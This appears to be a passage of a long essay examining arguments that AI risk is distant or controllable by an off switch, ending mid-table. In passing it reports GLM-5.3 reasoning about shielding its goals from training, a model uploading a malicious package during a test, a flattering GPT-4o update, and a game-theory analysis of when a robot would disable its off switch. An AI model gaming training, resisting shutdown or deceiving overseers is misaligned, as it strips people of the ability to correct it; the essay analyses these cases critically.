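The Apollo Research report *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) concerns the instrumental goal of keeping one's present goals. While reading records of routine tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, Højmark and Newman noticed that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. For example, it might consider that if it misbehaved now, training could reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more common. Sometimes it based its decisions partly on what kind of agent it wanted to be.

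Nobody had prompted this, and the tests did not mention training or future models. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it developed during reinforcement learning, from reasoning about how to earn reward. If they are right, a concern with what later versions will be like can arise without natural selection or deliberate design, contrary to line 3.

In the examples Højmark and Newman found, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. Developers might welcome a model that protects its honesty from bad training. But a model with a bad goal could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training leaves the goal intact, and pursue it afterwards. They do not report that GLM-5.3 did this. The goal-protecting reasoning appeared only occasionally, in tests of the finished model, where nothing the model did could affect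 its weights. They want researchers to look for it in records from training, where it could influence what the model becomes.

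## Machine intelligence as a distant problem

A critic can dispute only the urgency claim, granting that machines may one day surpass us and pursue harmful goals but denying that anyone needs to act yet. Some critics said that a machine with a brain's abilities would need impossible amounts of hardware, and others that the brain is too complicated for us to understand in time. Others said that such machines are centuries away. People often treat these as one argument, but they rest on different evidence.

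### Tubes and pennies

John Troll wrote in The Atlantic Monthly in 1954 that a brain made of vacuum tubes would not fit in the Empire State Building, and he was right. ENIAC, an American computer from 1945, had about 18,000 tubes in cabinets that filled roughly 70 cubic metres, or nearly 4 litres per tube. At that density, a brain with one tube for each of 10 billion cells would take up about 39 million cubic metres, and the building holds about one million. At ENIAC's 8 watts per tube, the brain would also use more electricity than the United States then generated.

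But the estimate applies only to machines made of tubes, and companies were already selling transistors in 1954. A single phone chip now holds more than 10 billion of them. (A transistor does far less than a nerve cell, so nobody has a brain in their pocket, but size is no longer the obstacle.)

Ten years later the obstacle was money. The price of a copied brain in Burck's Fortune article, more than $1 quintillion, was about 100 million times what the article's own figures give:

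| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 10¹⁰ × $0.05 | $0.5 billion |
| Connections | 10¹⁰ × 100 × $0.01 | $10 billion |
| Total | | $10.5 billion |

The printed total appears to come from connecting every cell to every other cell. That makes about 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ connections, counting each pair twice, and at a cent each they cost $1 quintillion.

The error made a large government project look absurd. A quintillion dollars was more than a million years of American output at the 1964 level, while $10.5 billion was less than half of what the Apollo programme cost. Even if every cell had 10,000 connections, the highest number in the article, the cost would have been about $1 trillion, or a year and a half of output.

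Burck allowed that a machine could probably reproduce some of the brain's functions with vastly fewer cells. Samuel's main objection in the article, which cheaper parts do not answer, was that nobody knew enough about the brain's wiring to build a reasonable copy. He said the odds would improve only as people came to understand thinking better.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who also founded a brain research institute, developed the objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article he wrote with Mark Greaves for MIT Technology Review. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that by about 2045 machine intelligence would vastly exceed all human intelligence combined.

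Kurzweil's forecast relied on the steady doubling of computing power. Wladawsky-Berger (2015), a former IBM executive who quotes Allen at length, illustrates such growth with the old story of a chessboard that holds one grain of rice on the first square and twice as many on each square that follows. The first half of the board holds about 4 billion grains, the crop of one large field. By the last square, the heap is bigger than Mount Everest. If computing power doubled every 18 months from 1958, it reached the second half of the board in 2006, after 32 doublings.

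Allen and Greaves replied that better hardware only runs today's software faster. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists the three ways they considered to make smarter software: understand the brain scientifically, copy a brain, or build an equivalent from scratch. They thought all three needed discoveries that would not come on schedule. For example, even a perfect scan of a brain would be useless to someone who didn't know how the brain's parts behave.

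Allen and Greaves also thought discoveries get harder, an effect they called the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more often they have to revise their theories. Allen and Greaves accepted that the brain is finite and that the brake would release one day, but they expected people to still be wondering at the end of the 21st century whether the singularity was near.

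A brake of this kind slows progress but doesn't necessarily stop it. Suppose that each discovery takes twice as much work as the one before, and that the amount of research doubles every two years. Researchers then make one discovery every two years. Human-level AI would take 20 years if it is 10 discoveries away, and 200 years if it is 100 away. The argument therefore requires estimates of both how many discoveries remain and how quickly they will come, and Allen and Greaves gave no figures for either. AI Impacts makes a similar criticism.

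Allen and Greaves's more serious mistake was to assume that engineers must understand thinking before they can build a machine that does it. Without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, they wrote, "we can't create the software" (quoted on the web page *Existential risk from AI*). Neuroscientists still lack that understanding, as Allen and Greaves expected, but developers created language models anyway by training networks whose workings they did not understand. The developers then had to study the models to find out how they did arithmetic.

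Allen and Greaves came close to describing how this would happen when they observed that children first acquire general knowledge and then refine it, while AI researchers built systems with deep knowledge of narrow subjects and tried to combine them. Developers now train language models in the order children learn, first on text about almost every subject and then on particular skills.

### "Relax"

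Brooks was more confident about the date and relied less on a theory of the brain. In his 2014 essay, which Robohub reprinted, he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought that with spectacular luck, AI would have "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years. His best evidence was an analogy with flight. People had flown winged aircraft for more than a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, as birds do. Faster computers helped, but the engineers also had to work out the mathematics of stalling.

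Part of this argument has held up. Many physical tasks are still difficult for robots, and Robohub reported in November 2026 that AI100, Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, lists embodied AI, which acts through a physical body, among the open grand challenges. But Brooks also assumed that AI would have to match a lizard before it could do anything cleverer. Software has since proved famous theorems and broken into companies' networks without first matching a lizard.

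Brooks also cited a study of 95 past predictions of human-level AI, from which he concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". He then told readers to relax because human-level AI would take centuries. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, pointed out the mismatch between these two claims in a comment that MIRI reproduces. Sotala took the same evidence to show that human-level AI might come soon or a long time from now, and that nobody should be too confident either way.

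Two months later Brooks seemed to agree. In his essay for Edge's 2015 collection, excerpted in MIRI's selection, he wrote of the research still needed that "we really have no idea how hard it will be". He recalled that many researchers had been wrongly sure that backpropagation had no future. But he compared people who feared runaway AI with someone who sees a more efficient car engine and expects warp drives to follow. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because human brains prove that general intelligence is physically possible, while nobody knows whether a warp drive is.

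The physicist Freeman Dyson gave the shortest answer in the Edge collection. In *I Could Be Wrong* (Dyson, 2015), he wrote that thinking machines did not exist and were unlikely to exist in the foreseeable future. He added that if he was right, the question was irrelevant, and if he was wrong, "as I often am", his thoughts about it were irrelevant.

If Dyson was wrong, his own thoughts were irrelevant, but the question still mattered a great deal. His argument therefore gave people no reason to ignore the question if they thought he had a fair chance of being wrong, a possibility he acknowledged in his title.

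### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most quoted comparison in a 2015 interview. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* quotes him as saying that he does not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he does not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said Mars might be crowded and polluted in hundreds of years, but working on that now was not productive.

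Ng expected a long wait because he thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people learn by a very different method. He was partly right about the algorithms, because the network design behind today's language models appeared in 2017. But that was only two years after the interview, and these models became excellent translators even though they still need far more text than a person does.

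The comparison also depends on how much warning people would get. If a Martian colony starts with 1,000 people and grows by 2 percent a year, close to the Earth's peak population growth rate, it takes about 700 years to reach a billion. The colonists can count themselves every year and foresee overcrowding generations ahead. AI developers can measure how a model performs on tests, but they may not know in advance which abilities the next round of training will produce.

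Ng's more careful claim was that the danger was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that", and he thought that machines taking people's jobs was a bigger worry. Not knowing how to make progress would be a good reason for one researcher to work on something else, even if the danger were real. But a problem can be urgent before anyone knows how to solve it, and researchers can work on finding out what would be useful.

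### What the forecasts were worth

The study that Brooks cited, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), covers 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date, and Armstrong reduced each of those to a single year for the arrival of human-level AI. Gaps of fifty years between the forecasts were quite common.

The study tested two jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that they predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. This was false, since only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be checked fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that AI is always about twenty years away. This had some truth in it, since 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

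Armstrong and Sotala gave a good explanation for the poor record of AI predictions. Experts make reliable judgments when they get quick feedback, and someone who predicts AI in twenty years gets none for twenty years. The result of steady work is also much easier to predict than the date of a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved when they wrote. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem.

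One of the study's findings was simply wrong. Brooks had repeated its conclusion that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had reached a prediction and not whether they were experts. Good, Kurzweil and Brooks himself each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data:

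| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The numbers are small, but the groups clearly differ. The difference doesn't show which group knows best. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so they may have been optimistic before they became experts.

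In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Among respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, they were 2024, 2050 and 2070.

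The survey's sample is weak, because only 170 of the 549 people invited replied, and 115 of those 170 had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The most cited authors are a better check, though only 29 of them replied. They put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at 21 percent on average, compared with 31 percent for all respondents.

So a typical respondent from that list thought there was a one in ten chance of such machines within about eleven years. The field did not expect centuries of safety, though Brooks and Ng were entitled to disagree. Bostrom, whom Searle had accused of warning that superintelligence would come "soon", thought the survey's dates were too early. MIRI quotes him as saying that 10 percent seemed too low a probability for there being no such machine by 2075, or even 2100.

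### The sceptics' record

For half a century, the sceptics judged timing better than the enthusiasts. In 1964 the MIT researcher Marvin Minsky predicted that computers would in many ways be smarter than people within thirty years. He also told Burck that hard work might produce a machine capable of "a reasonable conversation" in five years. Simon still stood by his 1957 forecasts, which had three years left to run.

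John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT showed better judgment in the same article. They compared AI researchers to pioneers on the edge of a new continent who have tested their axes on twigs. The pioneers can in principle cut down any tree, but some trees may be miles thick, and the continent may be two light-years across.

Many of their colleagues were cautious too. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie described a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, the results of which Müller and Bostrom reproduce. Most of the answers put machines with adult human intelligence 50 years away or more, which now looks like a rather good forecast. Yet when asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, only about half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

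Forecasts could also be too cautious. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 50 were for more than fifty years away and 50 were for never.

### Arriving before the precautions

The case for starting work on precautions depends on the chance that intelligent machines arrive before those precautions are ready. A sceptic may therefore be right about the most likely arrival date and still be wrong about whether to start.

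Suppose that the precautions will take 20 years to develop, and that the machines have a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. If the chance is the same every year, delay has these effects:

| When work starts | When precautions are ready | Chance that machines arrive first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | In 20 years | 10% |
| In 10 years | In 30 years | 15% |
| In 20 years | In 40 years | 19% |
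| In 50 years | In 70 years | 31% |

By this estimate, the chance that the machines have arrived doesn't reach one half for about 130 years, and the average wait is about 190 years. Someone who accepts these numbers can truthfully say "it is probably more than a century away" and still face a one in ten chance that work started today will finish too late. Waiting 20 years to start nearly doubles that chance.

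To justify doing nothing, a critic has to show that machine intelligence is very unlikely to arrive before precautions could be ready. A wait of a "few hundred years" would be enough if the precautions took twenty years, but not if they took longer to develop than the machines. MIRI gives the example of general AI being 200 years away and *safe* general AI 250.

Not knowing when machine intelligence will arrive is no reason to be confident that it is far off. MIRI suggests that we may be like an educated person in 1850 thinking about heavier-than-air flight. The long history of failure gave that person good reason to doubt that it would come within sixty years, but no good reason to be sure that it was centuries off. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. MIRI adds that we may instead be like someone in 1750, with a much longer wait ahead, and that we cannot tell which.

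The calculation is consistent with Ng's argument if waiting shortens the work by as much as it delays the start. If ten years of progress would produce tools that cut the preparation from 20 years to 10, people who start in ten years will finish at the same time as people who start now. For some safety research, waiting does not delay the finish. Nobody in 2015 could have run the 2026 experiment that separated what o3's grader rewarded from what its developers wanted, because o3 did not exist.

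Other work could have started much earlier. In 1959 Samuel described reversed signs and misleading scores in a checkers program, and researchers could have used the computers of the day to study how to prevent such mistakes. MIRI also cites the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who explains that security usually lags behind new capabilities because researchers find the security of a technology uninteresting until somebody shows that the technology works, and businesses treat security as a cost that adds no new features. People who plan to wait for the right moment may therefore find that nobody else has started the work either.

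### When the forecasts became too slow

The enthusiasts have been more accurate in the most recent period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their six-month forecasts as six to eighteen months would have worked pretty well.

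Todd also assessed his own forecasts. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. He had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6. Forecasters missed by more on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they were 20 percentage points too low. Underestimating progress in hacking is more worrying than underestimating progress in mathematics, because defenders need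 time to prepare.

Eighteen months of fast progress doesn't prove that progress will continue, just as the failures of the 1960s didn't prove that it would never come. A machine can do well on tests and still be unable to do most human jobs, including nursing and plumbing. But Brooks and Ng claimed that the problem was centuries away, and the test results of 2026 leave little support for that claim.

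The pace might change again if AI speeds up its own development, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of this. In October 2026, it found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's report "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet". Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

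On 29 November The News International published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains.

The two accounts can be reconciled. If research is getting harder, as Allen and Greaves argued, AI may be doing much of the extra work needed to keep progress steady. The index would then rise at its old rate, but would have slowed without AI. Kavukcuoglu may also have been exaggerating, or things may have changed in a month. An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, though the company produced both. Neither account describes an explosion, but steady improvement has been fast enough to exceed most forecasters' predictions.

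### AI as a normal technology

The most serious current argument for a slow timetable comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower process in which people and organisations adopt those products and change how they work. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

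Those who expect AI to spread slowly compare it to electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had redesigned their buildings, production lines and jobs around many small motors. Hospitals, banks and power companies have even more reason to adopt AI slowly, because mistakes are expensive and regulators often forbid untested methods.

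*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. It also warns that readers who warmed to the idea because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. The argument is about how societies absorb a technology, so the quality of one model does little to support or refute it.

This position is stronger than Ng's. It is compatible with most of the results that proved the forecasters wrong, because a system can score 94 percent on a mathematics test without changing how hospitals work. It also fits the history of earlier technologies better than the assumption that a clever invention changes everything at once.

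Slow adoption mainly restrains people who are being careful, which weakens the argument that it makes machine intelligence a distant problem. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package during a misconfigured test, fifteen systems installed the package, and no hospital or bank had to approve the model first. An attacker can also use AI to find holes in a network without waiting for the network's owner to reorganise the business.

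Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders use AI too, and that leaving a test machine connected to the internet is carelessness that ordinary safety engineering is meant to prevent. They reject the idea that controlling AI requires drastic intervention, but they want governments and companies to start now on making society more resilient to accidents and misuse, by strengthening defences and gathering better evidence of harm.

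## Safeguards and the off switch

Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent many accidents with AI. Others have drawn a stronger conclusion from the same hope. Machines are tools, they argue, tools come with safeguards, and if a machine misbehaves anyway, someone can pull the plug. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *The Off Switch*, attributes this argument to "Sarah", a fictional AI researcher who isn't worried about advanced AI because "we can just turn off systems if they become a problem". Written out, it is:

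1. People can build safeguards into a machine and can cut its power.
2. So people can stop a machine that is doing harm.
3. People who can stop a machine will do so before the harm is serious.
4. So we need not worry about harm from machines.

Line 3, the linking premise, holds only if someone notices the trouble in time and is willing to accept the losses from stopping, and if the switch still works when they use it.

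Turing mentioned the switch only as a concession. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he said that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he did not explain how they would recognise those moments.

### Asimov's Three Laws

The novelist Isaac Asimov grew tired of stories in which robots destroy their creators, and in 1940 he began writing a different kind. Asimov (1964), in *The Rest of the Robots*, asked readers to think of a robot "as simply another artifact". Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, so engineers would surely build safeguards into robots too. His own robots had three laws built into their brains:

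1. A robot may not injure people, or let them come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the other two laws.

Asimov admitted that the safety might not be perfect, but thought it would be "as complete as men can make it". This was optimistic, since crews on nineteenth-century steamboats sometimes weighted down the safety valves to get more speed. He also assumed that human engineers would design a robot's thought processes and could therefore build the laws into them. Developers can train a language model to follow rules, but they can't yet confirm from its weights that it always will.

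Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated Asimov's stories as tests of a design and found problems with the meaning of even simple words. In one story, a robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it and ruins the controls, because the robot is much stronger than a person. In another, a mind-reading robot decides that unwelcome answers would injure people, so it tells them what they want to hear. Gunn (2021), in *I, Robot by Isaac Asimov*, described a robot on Mercury that circles a pool of selenium at the distance where its orders exactly balance its duty to protect itself.

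Asimov needed plots, and he was relieved that the Three Laws of Robotics were ambiguous enough to supply them, so his stories are no guide to how often real safeguards would fail. But they do show that rules, unlike a physical safeguard such as a banister, depend on interpretation.

The laws even leave some doubt about the off switch. Self-protection ranks last, so a robot apparently has to let people dismantle it if they order it to. But Clarke notes that in the stories, a robot need not obey an order to destroy itself if obeying would harm someone. This exception makes sense for a robot performing surgery, but a robot could also refuse because it wrongly believed that people would come to harm without it.

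### Computers as tools

In 1964 Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at MIT, told U.S. News & World Report that a computer could be dangerous in irresponsible hands, "just like a knife", but that nobody would think of banning knives. Half a century later Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and Russell's co-author on the standard textbook, also concluded that "Computers are tools".

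In *Ask Not Can Machines Think*, Norvig (2015) agreed with the pessimists that nobody knows how to build large, complex AI systems safely and reliably. He also accepted that programs that learn can make new mistakes that are harder to predict, that programs that act on their own can make errors a person might have caught, and that designers who describe the wrong desires get the wrong results. But he held that all of this is true of other complex systems too, so adding AI "doesn't fundamentally change things".

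Norvig's examples are less reassuring than his conclusion. He wrote that the internal combustion engine has served people well for 150 years but also leads to a million deaths a year. He also wrote that the framers of the US Constitution made an error in specifying what they wanted, by which he meant allowing slavery, and that more than 600,000 people died in correcting it. Such failures are not peculiar to AI, as Norvig said, but the fact that familiar systems can also fail on this scale is no reason to expect a new one to be safe.

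The comparison with a knife also overlooks how much less control a user has over what an AI agent does. The agent is still a tool in the sense that somebody is using it for a purpose. But a knife does nothing between uses, and whoever holds it controls every cut. Someone who tells an AI agent to fix a website chooses the goal, while the agent chooses the steps, perhaps hundreds of them.

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University made a more specific claim about control. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, argued that an explosion requires a system that can do four things:

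1. Carry out experiments on the world.
2. Discover shortcuts that make otherwise impossible computations manageable.
3. Design new computers and algorithms that use those shortcuts.
4. Give the new systems the autonomy and resources to repeat the process.

Dietterich thought only the fourth was dangerous, and that people could prevent it by limiting the resources new systems receive. Some critics had objected that a devious system might talk people into giving it more. He replied that this makes great science fiction, but that in practice such limits are easy to set, and engineers set them "every day" when they test new devices.

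Engineers set such limits every day, but they get some of them wrong. In the incidents Anthropic described in September 2026, the models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. If engineers set a limit correctly 999 times in 1,000, a laboratory that runs 20,000 tests should expect about 20 mistakes. That failure rate is tolerable when testing a new printer, but much less so if one mistake is enough to release something that people can't get back under control.

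Dietterich still ended by warning against giving autonomy to systems that are beyond people's understanding and control. Companies now run agents built on models they only partly understand. Limits may be easy to set, as he claimed, but people may not set them when a less restricted system would be more useful.

### Wiener on timing

Wiener had answered the argument in 1960, in the *Science* article that provoked Samuel. He reported that people took a machine's operation to be "at any time open to human interference". His reply does not require the machine to resist:

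1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines work much faster than people.
2. So a machine may finish a task long before anyone understands how it did it.
3. To prevent a disaster, people need to know that one is coming while they can still act.
4. So people may fail to prevent a disaster even though they could have stopped the machine at any moment.

Wiener compared the operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles may be healthy but give them no sense of their body's position. These patients can't stand up because they don't know when they are starting to fall. Similarly, an operator with a perfect off switch but no information doesn't know when to use it.

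He also gave the example of a driver who reacts too late to avoid a wall. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before touching the brake. If the wall is 40 metres away when it comes into view, the quality of the brakes makes no difference. In general, a stop prevents the harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is done.

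An off switch shortens only the third of these times. Knight Capital's defective code cost the firm about $10 million a minute while its staff worked out what was wrong. The harm can also be slow, as in Wiener's bottle factory, where the owner has months in which he could stop production.

Engineers can reply that automatic stops handle the problem of speed well. A fuse cuts the current before anyone has understood the fault, and stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. But someone has to know in advance what an automatic stop should measure. A fuse responds only to current, so it won't prevent a fire caused by a toaster that is drawing the normal amount.

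With learning machines, this is often the hardest part. In a 2015 essay that MIRI excerpts, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan asked how we would know when a machine had moved on to parts of a problem that it isn't good at. Wiener's own remedy was for our understanding of machines to develop at the same pace as their performance. That would take a great deal of work, which would be unnecessary if the dismissal were right.

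### The off-switch game

A switch is also useless if the machine has disabled it. The robot that had to serve dinner at eight had a reason to keep people from using its switch, because being switched off could only make dinner less likely. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) what kind of machine would have a reason to leave its switch alone.

Their game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action, such as throwing out the human's old papers, and has three choices. It can switch itself off, act at once without giving her the chance to stop it, or tell her its plan and wait, leaving her free to switch it off.

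Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she wants the papers gone, which would make the action worth +10 to her. There is a 40 percent chance that she needs them, which would make it worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. To compare the choices, the robot multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
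| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, and leave the switch to her | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Asking is best because the owner knows whether she needs the papers. If she does, she stops the robot and the outcome is worth 0 instead of −20; otherwise, she lets it go ahead. Her use of the switch gives the robot information about its own objective, so a robot whose objective is the same as hers has no reason to interfere with the switch.

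Waiting has no advantage if the robot treats a stop as a random event, like a lightning strike, rather than as her decision, which depends on whether the action is good. Suppose the robot assigns an 80 percent probability to her wanting the papers gone, so the expected value of acting is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it also expects a random stop half the time, the expected value of waiting is only 2, so it does better to disable the switch.

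A robot that is certain an action is worth +10 gains nothing by asking its owner first. It expects 10 whether it acts at once or asks an owner who never makes mistakes. If it thinks the owner might make a mistake, asking is worth less than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

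They modelled people who err mostly when little is at stake. It is simpler to suppose that the owner makes the wrong choice at a fixed rate, whatever the stakes. The robot then has a reason to ask her only if her error rate is below a certain limit:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking an owner who never errs | Highest error rate at which asking pays |
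|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 99 percent sure will stop deferring to a person who is wrong more than about one time in fifty. Someone who approves hundreds of an agent's requests a day could easily be wrong that often. The robot's confidence may also be misplaced, in which case it overrides the person when she is right. Two later papers support the general pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief the robot may hold and any kind of human irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too sure of what an irrational person wants.

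Making the robot less certain could fix this, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. They also note that in their model the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. A robot that could learn this in other ways would need the switch less.

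The game supports the optimists on one important point, since it describes a capable machine with a positive reason to let people switch it off. But somebody has to build the machine that way. Sarah's argument assumes that the switch will work whatever the machine's objective is, and the last row of the table shows that it may not. Developers train a language model to behave well and test whether it does. They don't give it an explicit list of what people might want, with a probability for each, so the theorem does not guarantee that their models will leave the switch alone.

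### Hosted and downloaded models

The best evidence for the argument is that companies do switch their systems off, so a misbehaving chatbot is still under its maker's control. In March 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release, after users had taught it to post racist messages. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and reversed it within days. Both were hosted models, which run on computers the company controls. The company can limit what such a model does, block a customer or restore an earlier version, and the change takes effect for everyone. Nothing in either case suggests that the model tried to stop the company.

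Both companies had little to lose by stopping. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT to make way for a newer model, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many of them complained. Hadfield-Menell lists the expense of turning a system off among the ordinary engineering problems, which arise even when the machine does nothing to prevent a shutdown. The expense matters most when the evidence of danger is weak. If a shutdown would cost $10 million and a warning has a 5 percent chance of being right, a company that considers only money won't stop the system unless the harm would exceed $200 million.

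Open-weight models have no central off switch, because their developers publish the weights for download and anyone with suitable computers can run them. If 10,000 organisations hold copies and 99 percent of them delete theirs, 100 still have the model, and any one of them can copy it again. Wiener described a version of this problem in 1964, when he told U.S. News & World Report that people could decide whether to use the machines, but that their availability "cannot be turned off".

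In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and it worked, even after a 2012 warning from Congress. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that if the models become similarly entrenched, the committees expect removing them to take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

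The details come from the companies themselves. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and they summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, not counting those that cost less than $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid the developers or signed a contract with them, so the developers have no account to suspend. The committees also found that much of the use is hard to track, and nobody can switch off a model without knowing where it runs.

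The report, written by two Republicans who want American companies to build alternatives, is about dependence on China, not machines escaping control. Its warning of several years also looks too long for a single firm. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, and said it could drop most of the others more easily. But six months is a long time to wait if the model is doing harm, and replacing it at DoorDash would leave every other copy running.

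## Why the dismissals persuaded

Many of the dismissals fail at a step that a careful reader can find in a few minutes, yet capable people accepted them for decades, partly for good reasons.

### Feeble machines and false alarms

The arguments were fairly accurate about the machines of their day. Troll was right that a brain made of vacuum tubes would not fit in the Empire State Building, and a payroll program does only what it is programmed to do. In *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* (1984), the Stanford English professor William Chace assured an audience of alumni that their anxieties about computers were baseless. He based this on his experience as "a rank amateur user of an IBM-PC", which he had found more capable than he expected but also more limited. He was right that the IBM PC was not a threat, but he could learn very little from using one about the machines of 2026.

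Earlier alarms had also turned out to be exaggerated. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes the work of Charles Yood, a historian who found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases about frightening computers in IBM's archives. In the 1950s office workers read that "mechanical brains" would make them obsolete, while consultants promised their employers enormous savings. By the end of the decade, most business computers were doing simple jobs such as payroll. A government study of 20 companies in 1961 found that a new computer had affected 2,800 employees, and that the companies had laid off nine of them. (Yood thinks this figure is a little misleading, because some companies moved people to other departments and waited for women to leave when they married or had children.)

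People who remember such episodes reasonably discount the next alarm. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past panics over technology, counts Wiener's warnings among them and says they did not come true. But past false alarms are weaker evidence against a warning about human survival, because if such a warning had come true, nobody would be left to record it.

### Simon's predictions

AI researchers gave people another good reason for distrust. In 1957 Herbert Simon delivered a lecture, written with Allen Newell, in which he said that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts, including four predictions for the next ten years:

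| Predicted by 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
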